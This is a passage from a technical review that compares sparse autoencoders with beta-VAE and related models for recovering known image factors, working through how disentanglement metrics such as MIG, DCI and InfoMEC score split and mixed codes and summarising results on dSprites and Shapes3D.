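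A second experiment varied how many dimensions each cluster occupied, from 6 to 126. TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster, and generally explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the number of dimensions in that cluster. The other three SAEs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. In *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), a shorter account of this work, Hindupur and colleagues conclude that plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare how well SAEs find concepts.

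Hindupur and colleagues also trained SAEs with 200 latents on the vision model DINOv2's activations for photographs from ten classes. SpaDE's best latents identified the classes most accurately, with a perfect F1 for a few of them, including French horns and petrol pumps. But each photograph belongs to only one class, and the researchers acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. The ten floor hues in Shapes3D are also mutually exclusive, but each occurs with every wall hue.

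Bhalla and colleagues prove that this is a serious problem for SAEs based on prototypes. Suppose an activation is the sum f + w of a vector for the floor hue and a perpendicular vector for the wall hue. A prototype close to real data must be close to one of these sums, so it represents a pair of hues, and its distance from f alone is about the length of w. Prototypes at 2f and 2w, each with a weight of one half, would reproduce the sum, but they would be far from any data, and SpaDE's training pulls prototypes towards the inputs that activate them. SpaDE would therefore tend to learn the 100 pairs of hues instead of the 20 separate hues. An ordinary SAE can add f and w without this restriction, so SpaDE seems a poor choice for Shapes3D, even though it did best on separate clusters.

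### Factors that only some images have

If some Shapes3D scenes had no object, those scenes would have no values for object hue, scale or shape, and a code with one latent per value would need three active latents for them instead of six. None of the four datasets described earlier has images with missing factors, but photographs do. Most photographs contain no bicycle, for example, so they have no value for bicycle colour.

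An SAE can leave an object's latents at zero when the object is absent from the image. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues call this adaptive sparsity, because the set of active latents changes with the input. They argue that VAEs tend towards fixed sparsity, using the same latents for every input.

The difference arises because an inactive latent is zero in an SAE but random noise with variance 1 in a VAE. A linear decoder that gives the latent any weight adds this noise to the reconstruction. The decoder can block the noise by setting the weight to zero, but because it uses the same weights for all images, it would also lose the latent for images that contain the object.

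Suppose the decoder has a weight of 1 for the latent and an output noise variance of 0.01. When the object is absent and the latent's mean is zero, making the latent inactive removes its KL penalty but adds 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50 nats of reconstruction loss. Keeping its variance at 0.01 adds only 0.5 nats of reconstruction loss and 1.8 nats of KL. The VAE's total loss is therefore lower when the latent stays precise, even for images without the object.

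A nonlinear decoder can also use some permanently active latents to determine which of the others to ignore. Lu and colleagues accept that this is possible, but argue that it is hard to learn and needs a powerful decoder, which might instead overfit the training images. Their argument is therefore strongest for linear decoders and supports only a tendency for the deep decoders that beta-VAE uses on images.

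Their own model, VAEase, changes one step of a VAE. Before decoding, it multiplies each sampled latent by a gate:

z̃_j = (1 − σ_j) z_j.

An inactive latent has σ_j close to 1, so the gate closes and the decoder receives almost zero. An active latent has a small σ_j and passes through nearly unchanged. The table applies this to the absent-object example.

| Latent's variance when the object is absent | Cost in a VAE (nats) | Cost in VAEase (nats) |
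|---|---|---|
| 1 (inactive) | 50 | 0 |
| 0.01 (active) | 2.3 | 2.2 |

VAEase can switch a latent off for one image and still use it for others. The gate has no parameters of its own. Giving σ to the decoder as an extra input would not work, because the decoder could ignore z and reconstruct the image from σ.

Lu and colleagues prove that, as the decoder's assumed noise approaches zero, the best VAEase solution reconstructs the data and uses the right number of latents for almost every input. The proof assumes that the data lie on several curved surfaces, or manifolds, and that the model has at least as many latents as the sum of the manifolds' dimensions. They also prove that ordinary VAEs fail to do this for some datasets.

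This advantage should disappear on dSprites and Shapes3D, where every factor is present in every image and a fixed set of active latents is therefore enough.

### What the VAEase experiments measured

Lu and colleagues tested the theory on two artificial datasets. The first had 500,000 points spread over three 4-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space, and the models had 20 latents and a linear decoder. The second had four curved manifolds, with 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, in a 100-dimensional space, and the models had 60 latents and a nonlinear decoder. For each subspace or manifold, the researchers averaged the size of each latent's value (or its σ, in the variational models) and split the latents into active and inactive groups. The table gives the number of active latents.

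| Model | Three linear subspaces | Four curved manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| True number of dimensions | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| TopK SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 15, 28, 39, 31 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |

All the models reconstructed the data almost perfectly. On the linear subspaces, the VAE used 13 latents everywhere, as expected from the argument for fixed sparsity. This is close to the 12 that the three subspaces need in total. On the curved manifolds it used about 20, well below the total of 30, so its nonlinear decoder probably reused some latents for more than one manifold.

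The TopK SAE used up to ten latents for a single linear subspace, though four would be enough. With k = 4, it could activate at most four latents at once, but different points from the same subspace activated different sets of latents.

Real images don't have a known number of dimensions, so Lu and colleagues compared how many latents the models needed to reach a similar reconstruction error on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST.

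| Model | MNIST: error | MNIST: active latents | Fashion-MNIST: error | Fashion-MNIST: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 10.4 | 19.1 | 8.69 | 19.0 |
| TopK SAE | 10.1 | 16.0 | 8.11 | 15.0 |
| VAE | 9.81 | 18.0 | 8.42 | 18.1 |
| VAEase | 9.71 | 16.2 | 8.39 | 12.4 |

VAEase used clearly fewer latents than the VAE on clothing, but only slightly fewer on digits. TopK used about as few on digits and had the lowest error on clothing, though the researchers had to choose k for it. The gap between VAEase and the VAE was much larger on activations from a Pythia language model, where VAEase used 22.5 latents on average and the VAE used 87.9.

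The set of active latents also changed little from image to image. Lu and colleagues counted the latents that were active for one image but not for another. On MNIST, the average was 0.31 for two images of the same digit and 0.49 for different digits. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 0.68 within a class and 2.11 between classes. VAEase therefore used mostly the same latents for all digits, while its active latents varied more with the type of clothing.

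None of these experiments tested whether a latent matches a factor. Rotating the four latents for one of the linear subspaces would mix the original coordinates without changing the count or the reconstruction. A model can therefore find how many variables it needs without separating them. The code with one latent per factor value would do badly on such a count because it uses 113 latents for the five factors in dSprites.

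### Why noise disrupts a TopK code

VAEase gets its sparsity from the gate. A more direct way to combine the two methods is to add a VAE's noise and KL penalty to a TopK SAE. Baker and Li (2025) did this in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, hoping that the noise would blur the distinctions between nearly identical latents and so lead to more general features. Their encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent, samples a value, and keeps the k values furthest from zero. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* instead trained SAEs on a VAE's activations for dSprites and Shapes3D.

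Existing implementations fixed the variance at 1 and never drew a sample. The KL penalty then reduces to ½‖μ‖², so the model is a TopK SAE with a penalty on large values. After Baker and Li matched five implementation details, such as decoder weight initialization, they found no measurable difference between the two.

Turning the noise on made the reconstruction much worse. On activations from a one-layer language model, with 2,048 latents and k = 256, an ordinary TopK SAE explained 90% of the variance. With noise and a very weak KL penalty, the figure fell to 33%. Removing the penalty altogether raised it only to 35%, so the noise caused almost all of the drop.

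In an ordinary VAE, a little noise changes each latent's value and the decoder's output only slightly. With TopK, the same noise can change which latents are kept. Suppose k = 1 and two latents have means of 1.00 and 0.98. If each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the second exceeds the first about 44% of the time. The decoder then uses the second latent's direction instead of the first's, even though the input is the same.

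In a trained TopK SAE, the median gap between the last selected value and the first rejected one was 0.0001. The smallest noise possible in Baker and Li's model had a standard deviation of about 0.05. When they encoded the same token twice at a larger noise level, the two sets of 256 latents shared only about 50, compared with 32 for random sets. The noise affected strong latents as well as those near the cutoff.

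A wide dictionary makes this worse, because idle latents also receive noise. Among 1,000 latents with a mean of zero, about 45 will be more than two standard deviations from zero on any one input, and some of these will displace latents that carry information. In Baker and Li's example, 24% of the selected latents had a mean of exactly zero. A beta-VAE with 10 latents has few idle ones, and its decoder can learn to ignore them.

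Reducing the noise helped, but even at the lowest noise level the model explained only 75% of the variance, and repeated encodings still selected quite different latents. BatchTopK did no better relative to its own noise-free version. JumpReLU selected latents more consistently, but noise changed how many were active, with averages ranging from 122 to 331 against a target of 256. Even when the average was close to the target, JumpReLU explained at most 79% of the variance, compared with 92% without noise.

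VAEase avoids random selection because its gate depends on σ, which the encoder computes without noise. Baker and Li suggest other remedies, including a prior that gives each latent a positive probability of being exactly zero. They trained all their models on one layer of one small language model, so the damage could be larger or smaller for images, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of data.

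## How recovery is scored, and how the scores treat wide codes

A disentanglement score compares a model's latents with the known factor values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A code with one latent per factor value is perfect under some common scores and gets zero under others, so the choice of score can decide a comparison between SAEs and beta-VAE.

The scale factor in Shapes3D makes the differences easy to calculate. It has eight values, each present in one eighth of the images. Three codes represent it differently:

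- a 6-latent code, in which one latent equals the scale
- the 57-latent code described earlier, in which eight latents each switch on for one scale
- a 77-latent code, which replaces the 57-latent code's scale and shape latents with 32 latents, one for each combination of scale and shape.

The 57-latent code splits scale across several latents. The 77-latent code also mixes it with shape.

### Scores that hold a factor fixed

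The original beta-VAE score is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to identify which factor is shared within pairs of images. The two images in each pair have the same value of that factor and differ at random in the others. The classifier's input is the absolute difference between the two images in each latent, averaged over many pairs that share the same factor.

All three codes score well. In the 77-latent code, the active combination of scale and shape differs in 75% of pairs when scale is held fixed, 87.5% when shape is held fixed and 97% when neither is. With enough pairs in each average, a linear classifier can distinguish these cases, so the score approaches 1 even though every relevant latent mixes two factors. Kim and Mnih found another failure, in which the beta-VAE described earlier that didn't encode orientation scored 100% (with shape left out), because the classifier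 could predict orientation whenever the latents for the other factors all varied.

Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, works as follows:

1. Choose a factor, fix it at one value, and encode a batch of images in which the other factors vary.
2. Divide each latent by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, and find the latent with the lowest variance in the batch.
3. Repeat for many batches, and assign each latent to the factor that was most often fixed when that latent won.
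4. Report how often this assignment identifies the fixed factor.

The 6-latent and 57-latent codes both score 1. In the 57-latent code, fixing the scale keeps one scale latent on and the other seven off, so all eight have zero variance and picking any of them correctly identifies scale as the fixed factor. In the 77-latent code, fixing the scale keeps 28 of the 32 combination latents off, and fixing the shape keeps 24 off. If the software breaks ties at random, each combination latent is picked equally often for both factors, so assigning it to one of them is right about half the time.

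These figures assume large batches. Kim and Mnih used 100 images per batch, which is too few for sparse codes. If a code had one latent for each of the 113 factor values in dSprites, about six orientation and position latents would be inactive by chance in a batch with the shape fixed, and the tie-break could select any of them. An SAE latent that is active on one image in 1,000 would be inactive in about 90% of batches, whichever factor was fixed.

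### Scores based on a gap

The mutual information I(z; v) is the number of bits that latent z reveals about factor v. The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two most informative latents for each factor:

MIG = average over factors of [I(z_best; v) − I(z_second; v)] / H(v).

Dividing by H(v), the factor's entropy, puts factors with different numbers of values on the same scale. It also means researchers must leave out colour in dSprites, which has only one value and so zero entropy.

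Scale has an entropy of 3 bits. In the 6-latent code, one latent reveals all 3 bits and the others reveal none, so the MIG for scale is 1. In the 57-latent code, each scale latent reveals

(1/8) × 3 + (7/8) × log₂(8/7) = 0.54 bits.

The eight latents each carry the same amount of information about scale, so the gap is 0, even though together they determine scale exactly. In the 77-latent code, the 32 combination latents each carry about 0.10 bits of information about scale, so the gap is again 0. MIG therefore cannot distinguish splitting from mixing here.

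Chen and colleagues designed the gap to penalise a second latent that is informative about the same factor. They wanted rotated codes to score low, and they saw no need for other latents to carry information about a factor that one latent already tracks reliably.

MIG can also fail to detect that one latent mixes several factors. Suppose a latent equals 4 × scale + shape, with scales numbered from 1 to 8 and shapes from 0 to 3. Each of its 32 values corresponds to one scale and one shape, so if no other latent carries information about either factor, MIG is 1 for both. *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (2020) proposes a companion score, MIG-sup, which measures the gap between how much each latent reveals about its top two factors. MIG-sup would be 0 for this latent. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) points out that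 MIG measures completeness (another name for compactness), as does the separated attribute predictability score (SAP).

SAP also measures the gap between the top two latents, but it ranks them by how accurately they predict the factor, using R² (the share of variance explained) for continuous factors. The 6-latent code scores 1. In the 57-latent code, the latents for the smallest and largest scales tie for the highest R², at 1/3, so the gap is again 0.

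### DCI and its separate parts

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which it scores separately. A researcher trains one predictor per factor, with the whole code as input, and records how important latent i is for predicting factor j as M_ij. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, give the formulas for F factors and d latents:

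D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_F P_ij, where P_ij = M_ij / Σ_k M_ik

C_j = 1 + Σ_i Q_ij log_d Q_ij, where Q_ij = M_ij / Σ_k M_kj.

D_i is 1 if latent i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall disentanglement score weights each D_i by the latent's share of the total importance. C_j is 1 if only one latent matters for factor j. Informativeness is the predictors' accuracy, and all three codes can score perfectly on it.

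Disentanglement is 1 for the 57-latent code, because none of its latents helps to predict a second factor. Its completeness for scale, if the eight latents are equally important, is

1 − log 8 / log 57 = 0.49.

If the combination latents in the 77-latent code matter equally for scale and shape, their disentanglement is 1 − log 2 / log 6 = 0.61, and completeness for scale is 0.20.

Completeness can rise when a code is widened with latents that go unused, so it favors large dictionaries. Adding unused latents to the 57-latent code until it had 16,384 would raise the completeness for scale from 0.49 to 0.79, though scale would still occupy eight latents. The effective number of latents, d^(1−C), where d is the code's width and C is completeness, is eight in both cases and would be easier to compare across models.

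### Correlation and what counts as a factor

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches each factor to a different latent so that the total correlation is as high as possible, then averages the absolute correlations:

MCC = (1/F) Σ_j |corr(z_match(j), v_j)|.

The 6-latent code scores 1 on the scale factor. In the 57-latent code, the latent for the smallest or largest scale matches best, and its correlation with scale is 1/√3 = 0.58 if the scales are equally spaced. A latent for one of the two middle scales has a correlation of 0.08.

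Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found the same effect in constructed codes that spread each factor over its own group of latents. Although the factors remained fully recoverable, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, while DCI disentanglement stayed close to 1.

Defining the target differently reverses the result. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) turned each value of a concept into its own yes-or-no variable before using MCC to score SAEs on a language model's activations. If scale is split into eight such variables, the 57-latent code scores 1, because each variable has a latent that matches it exactly. The single scale latent has an average correlation of only 0.33 with the eight variables, even if it may be matched to all of them. Which code scores better therefore depends on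 whether a researcher is looking for scale as a whole or for particular values of it, such as the third scale.

SAE researchers also use the name MCC for a different score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* defines it as the average cosine similarity between the SAE's decoder directions and the true directions, after one-to-one matching. This requires planted features whose directions are known, so it cannot be computed for an image factor such as scale. The benchmark also calculates an F1 score for how well each latent's activity agrees with the presence of its best-matching feature.

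### InfoMEC and the three codes compared

InfoMEC, which Kyle Hsu and colleagues introduced, scores modularity, explicitness and compactness. These are close to DCI's disentanglement, informativeness and completeness. It replaces the predictors' importances with N_ij, the mutual information between latent i and factor j divided by the factor's entropy:

InfoM = (average over latents of [max_j N_ij / Σ_j N_ij] − 1/F) / (1 − 1/F)

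InfoC = (average over factors of [max_i N_ij / Σ_i N_ij] − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d).

InfoE measures the fraction of uncertainty about each factor that a chosen type of predictor can remove using the whole code. InfoC uses the best latent's share of the total information about a factor instead of the gap between the two best latents, so it distinguishes two equally informative latents from eight. In the 57-latent code, InfoC is (1/8 − 1/57) / (1 − 1/57) = 0.11 when eight latents share the information equally.

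The table gives each score for scale, or for the latents that carry it.

| Score | 6 latents | 57 latents (scale split) | 77 latents (split and mixed with shape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE score | 1 | 1 | close to 1 |
| FactorVAE score, large batches | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| InfoM | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
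| InfoC | 1 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SAP | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DCI disentanglement, InfoM and the FactorVAE score penalise mixing but not splitting. MCC, completeness, InfoC, MIG and SAP penalise splitting, some much more severely than others. A low MIG for an SAE is therefore hard to interpret without a score for mixing, and a high MIG doesn't rule out mixing. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) reports MIG together with DCI disentanglement for this reason.

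The FactorVAE score is a weaker test of mixing than the table suggests. Julka and colleagues say that both it and the beta-VAE score penalise violations of modularity only weakly. In *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues gradually blended each of eight factors with its neighbour, and the beta-VAE score stayed perfect even when every latent was an equal mixture of two factors.

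### Is splitting a fault?

The case for penalising splitting is that a factor is a single variable, so a model that has found it should represent it as one. Someone who looks for "scale" in a dictionary and finds the latent for the fifth of eight scales has learned little about how the other seven are represented. Changing the scale would mean switching one latent off and another on, and nothing in the code shows that the two are related.

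Mueller and colleagues treat splitting as a failure to identify a concept fully. They labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and scored several kinds of SAE on 1,007 test sentences. Most latents responded to a single concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread over many latents (low completeness). Informativeness was also high. When predictors were limited to a small number of latents, their accuracy generally kept improving until they had about ten.

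Carbonneau and colleagues argue that modularity matters more than compactness, because some factors need more than one latent. Angles do, and factors such as lighting or a speaker's identity are bundles of simpler variables that nobody has fully listed. Penalising a model for using several latents for one of these factors penalises it for the researcher's choice of factors. Bricken and colleagues view feature splitting as a more detailed description, which supports the same conclusion for SAEs.

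Baykal and colleagues also prioritize modularity, arguing that a code with more latents than factors cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly complete. This is true only if the model uses every latent. A code with six useful latents and six unused ones can be perfect on both.

The dispute is partly about purpose, so a single number cannot settle it. Splitting a factor across several latents is much less damaging than mixing factors in one latent, because a researcher can combine the eight scale latents in a weighted sum, and each has a simple meaning on its own. But the researcher has to find the group first, and the factor labels that make this easy in Shapes3D don't exist for most networks. The number of latents per factor is therefore worth reporting as a drawback, separately from whether the latents mix factors.

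A similar dispute concerns rotated codes. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest that a good score should recognise separate factors even when they don't line up with individual latents. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) apply this idea in *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*. They fix a factor, find the direction in which the code varies least, average this direction over many batches, and compute MIG along the resulting directions. On Shapes3D, this raised MIG from 0.08 to 0.67 for an autoencoder called AVAE but only from 0.40 to 0.46 for beta-TCVAE, reversing their ranking.

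But the procedure uses the factor labels to find the directions, which disentanglement methods are supposed to do without labels. Its scores show that the factors have separate directions, but not that anyone inspecting the latents would notice them. The procedure also fails on the 57-latent code. The latents for each factor, such as the eight for scale, always add up to 1, so some directions never vary, whichever factor is fixed.

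### Dead latents, predictors and bins

Wide codes can also make the DCI formula undefined, because a dead latent has zero importance for every factor and its P_ij becomes 0/0. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) notes that latents irrelevant to the factors get a weight near zero in the overall score, so dead latents can be removed without changing it.

InfoM is more fragile because it gives every latent the same weight. If 57 of an SAE's 8,192 latents formed the perfect code and the rest were dead, InfoM would be −0.19 with the dead latents counted as zeros and 1 with them removed. Latents that are almost dead are harder to handle, since their tiny estimated information is mostly noise but counts as much as any other latent's. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that MIG-sup has the same weakness, and that there is no objective threshold for deciding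 which latents to keep.

DCI scores depend on the predictor used. Carbonneau and colleagues copied each factor into two or four latents and compared a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The random forest gave a completeness of 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four. Lasso gave 1.0 for both, because it used one copy and ignored the rest. Lasso also gave pure noise a disentanglement score above 0.3, because its few remaining weights looked like isolated links between latents and factors. Carbonneau and colleagues prefer random forests, but these are slow and need careful tuning, and overfitting makes their disentanglement and completeness scores too low.

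Scores based on mutual information don't require training a predictor, but they usually sort latent values into bins. Equal-width bins suit a VAE's latents, which are roughly bell-shaped, better than an SAE's. Suppose an SAE latent is zero on most images, between 0.5 and 1.5 when active, and 20 on one unusual image. Ten equal bins would each be 2 wide, so almost every active value would share a bin with zero, and the latent would appear to carry almost no information. Giving zero its own bin fixes this case.

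These choices affect which settings researchers select when they tune a model. Carbonneau and colleagues trained beta-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and number of latents on Cars3D and on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. They ranked the models with each score and found that the rankings often agreed only weakly and some were reversed.

### How a wide code can match by chance

The more latents a code has, the better the best match will be, even if the model has learned nothing. Joshi and colleagues measured this with random numbers in place of a code. With half as many latents as samples, and as many latents as factors, MCC reached 0.83. They derive a rough minimum for the score that m random latents will get from n samples:

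√(2 ln m / n).

They advise distrusting MCC when the number of latents exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. For very wide codes, this rule seems stricter than their formula implies, because the formula grows only with the logarithm of m. With 16,384 latents, the formula gives 0.14 for 1,000 images but only 0.03 for 20,000, even though 20,000 images is far too few under the rule. Rendered datasets can easily supply a sample large enough to remove most chance matches of this kind.

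A more serious kind of chance match remains however many images the researcher uses. An untrained SAE's latents are random combinations of its input, and with enough of them, some will happen to point along a factor. Suppose a host network's activations are a rotated copy of six independent factors with equal variance, and each latent is a random weighted sum of them. The best of six latents for a given factor would typically have a correlation of about 0.66 with it, and the best of 16,384 would have a correlation of about 0.99. If the six factors were only part of a 128-dimensional representation that varied equally in every direction, the best of 16,384 would reach only about 0.35. The risk is therefore greatest when the SAE is very wide and its input has few dimensions.

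Widening a code can also inflate its DCI disentanglement score. When Joshi and colleagues mixed five factors linearly into increasing numbers of latents, the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, though the codes remained thoroughly mixed. A plausible reason is that the predictors relied on the few latents that were nearly aligned with a factor.

### What a fair comparison needs

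A comparison of an SAE with beta-VAE should therefore include an untrained SAE of the same width and L0, applied to the same activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses controls of this kind, including one that shuffles only the decoder's directions. That control would not be useful for the factor scores above, because they depend only on the latents' values, which shuffling the decoder does not change.

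An SAE inherits whatever the host network has already separated, so the raw activations should be scored too, along with a supervised predictor that shows how much information about each factor is available. Mueller and colleagues included both of these controls and a randomly initialised SAE. Training a beta-VAE on the same activations would also separate the effect of the method from that of the input.

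Width also needs to be matched. One way is to allow both models the same number of latents per factor, choose those latents on one set of images and score them on another. The 57-latent code would score badly on scale with one latent and perfectly with eight. A curve of accuracy against the number of latents would show both results, so there would be no need to decide in advance whether splitting is a fault. Mixing would still need its own score, such as DCI disentanglement, reported for each factor because a good average can hide a factor that the model missed.

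Finally, the comparison needs several training runs and repeated scoring. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined scores for SAEs trained on language models. It repeated each evaluation five times on one SAE, and the standard deviation was about 0.2% of the mean for some scores but as high as 39% for others. It then compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained three times. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction. For several of the other 27 scores, a different variant scored best with each of the three training seeds.

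## Results on image benchmarks with known factors

Researchers have scored thousands of VAEs on dSprites, Shapes3D and similar datasets, but very few SAEs. Scores for the same VAE method vary greatly between training runs and between papers, so there is no single VAE score to compare SAEs against.

### Twelve thousand VAEs

Locatello and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in the 2019 paper that contains their impossibility theorem. They compared six methods: beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which lets the code carry more information during training. On each of seven datasets, they trained every method at six preset penalty strengths, with 50 models at each strength that differed only in random seed. This made 6 × 6 × 50 × 7 = 12,600 models, all with the same architecture. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled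 Representations* (2020), their short summary, reports that they computed more than 150,000 scores.

Four of the datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, Cars3D and SmallNORB. The other three were versions of dSprites, one with randomly coloured shapes, one with noisy backgrounds, and one with backgrounds taken from Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) added MPI3D, and the total number of models rose to more than 14,000.

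No method was consistently the best. The ranges of scores overlapped heavily, and a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, penalty strength added another 22 percentage points, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Locatello and colleagues conclude that the method matters less than the seed and the settings. This is true of the seed and the settings combined, but by this measure the method mattered more than penalty strength alone and almost as much as the seed.

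The seed would be less of a problem if researchers could recognise a good run without labels. Locatello and colleagues found no clear relationship between the disentanglement scores and the reconstruction error, the KL term, the overall training objective or the total correlation. They then chose a method and penalty strength on one labelled dataset and used them elsewhere with a new seed. The table shows how often the chosen settings did at least as well as a random choice.

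| Where the settings were chosen | At least as good as a random choice |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same score | 81.9% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.1% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.6% |
| Different dataset, different score | 52.7% |

Ties count as successes, so 52.7% is barely better than chance. Good settings transferred reliably only from dSprites to its coloured version. Settings therefore seem to transfer between different pictures of the same scene, as in the MPI3D experiment described earlier, but not between different scenes.

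Several of these methods are designed to reduce total correlation. Their penalties mostly act on the sampled latents, but researchers usually score the means that the encoder outputs. For beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, a stronger penalty lowered the total correlation of the samples but raised that of the means.

For example, suppose two nearly unused latents have means with a variance of only 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9, and each has noise with a variance of 0.99. The noise reduces the correlation between the samples to 0.009, so they have almost no total correlation, even though the means have a total correlation of 0.83 nats. DIP-VAE-I avoids this because it penalises covariances between the means directly.

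Locatello and colleagues also trained predictors of the factors on 10 to 10,000 labelled images. They couldn't confirm that predictors needed fewer labels when the codes were more disentangled. This is compatible with the advantage that *DSReg* found for unmixed latents, because their predictors could use all 10 latents at once, whereas the *DSReg* probes could use only a few.

### Why recent scores disagree

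The table gives some recent scores from *ARD-VAE*, *Diverse Dictionary Learning* and *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025). The FactorVAE score can be computed for any model, including FactorVAE itself.

| Dataset | Model | Runs | Scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | VAE | 5 | FactorVAE score 0.65, MIG 0.06 | *ARD-VAE* |
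| dSprites | beta-TCVAE | 5 | FactorVAE score 0.76, MIG 0.20 | *ARD-VAE* |
| dSprites | beta-VAE | 3 | DCI disentanglement 0.31, completeness 0.37 | *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework* |
| Shapes3D | VAE | 5 | FactorVAE score 0.56, MIG 0.13 | *ARD-VAE* |
| Shapes3D | beta-TCVAE | 5 | FactorVAE score 0.76, MIG 0.40 | *ARD-VAE* |
| Shapes3D | beta-VAE | 3 | MIG 0.17, SAP 0.22 | *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework* |
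| Shapes3D | FactorVAE | 3 | FactorVAE score 0.83, DCI disentanglement 0.48 | *Diverse Dictionary Learning* |
| MPI3D | FactorVAE | 3 | FactorVAE score 0.60, DCI disentanglement 0.35 | *Diverse Dictionary Learning* |

Some of these averages come from runs with very different scores. For example, the MIG of 0.40 for beta-TCVAE on Shapes3D has a standard deviation of 0.22. Other papers report much higher scores for related models. *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) reports an MIG of 0.50 on dSprites for DynamicVAE, which adjusts the weight of the KL term during training.

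Two papers report very different scores for DIP-VAE-II on Shapes3D. Its FactorVAE score is 0.64 in *ARD-VAE* and 0.996 in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework*, but its MIG is higher in the first paper, at 0.24 compared with 0.09. The second paper ranks DIP-VAE-II first by FactorVAE score and DCI, but beta-VAE first by MIG and SAP. It attributes this to DIP-VAE-II's latents predicting individual factors very well without matching them one to one.

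Colour is a likely place for this to happen. The ten hues in Shapes3D are evenly spaced around a colour circle, and *From Core to Detail* reports that its own model, a normalizing flow, used a pair of latents for each hue factor. Suppose one latent of a pair records the horizontal coordinate of the hue on the circle and the other the vertical coordinate, with the first hue at the far right. The horizontal latent then has six distinct values and reveals 2.52 of the 3.32 bits of information about the hue. The vertical latent has five values and reveals 2.32 bits. The MIG for this hue is

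(2.52 − 2.32) / 3.32 = 0.06,

even though neither latent responds to anything else. A code that did this for all three hues and was perfect on the other factors would have an MIG of 0.53 and a DCI disentanglement of 1.

The number of latents matters for the same reason. *ARD-VAE* gave most of its models six latents and called this a significant advantage, since Shapes3D has six factors. But six latents are too few to use a pair for each hue and still represent scale, shape and orientation separately. The limit might force a model to represent each hue with one latent, which would raise its MIG, or to mix factors, which would lower it. *ARD-VAE* also counts six factors in dSprites, presumably including the colour that never changes. Its own model determines how many latents to use, and it used 5.8 on average there, which is closer to six than to the five factors that vary.

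Papers also differ in how they choose their settings. *Multiple Invertible and Partial-Equivariant Function for Latent Vector Transformation to Enhance Disentanglement* chooses β from 1, 2, 4 and 10 for beta-VAE, but only from 4 and 6 for beta-TCVAE. It trains for 30 epochs (passes through the data) on dSprites, 67 on Shapes3D and 200 on Cars3D. Cars3D is so small that its 200 epochs amount to about 3.5 million images, compared with 22 million for dSprites and 32 million for Shapes3D. Locatello and colleagues object to tuning with disentanglement scores because computing them requires labels, which the methods are supposed to do without.

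Two papers can use the same metric name for different calculations. The original MIG used sampled latents, while Locatello and colleagues used the means and sorted them into 20 bins. For DCI, they measured importance with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. *Disentanglement in Difference* describes using linear classifiers on individual latents instead.

Metrics can rank models differently even when the models look equally good to a person. Locatello and colleagues show a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I trained on Shapes3D that seem about equally disentangled when one changes their latents and looks at the resulting images. The FactorVAE has twice the MIG, 0.66 against 0.33, but the DIP-VAE-I has the higher DCI disentanglement, 0.94 against 0.77.

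Papers that agree do not always provide independent evidence either. Saha and colleagues report the same DIP-VAE-II results on dSprites in *ARD-VAE* and in another paper, with a FactorVAE score of 60.70 ± 10.97 and an MIG of 0.08 ± 0.04. *ARD-VAE* describes these as averages over five seeds, but the other paper describes them as averages over ten.

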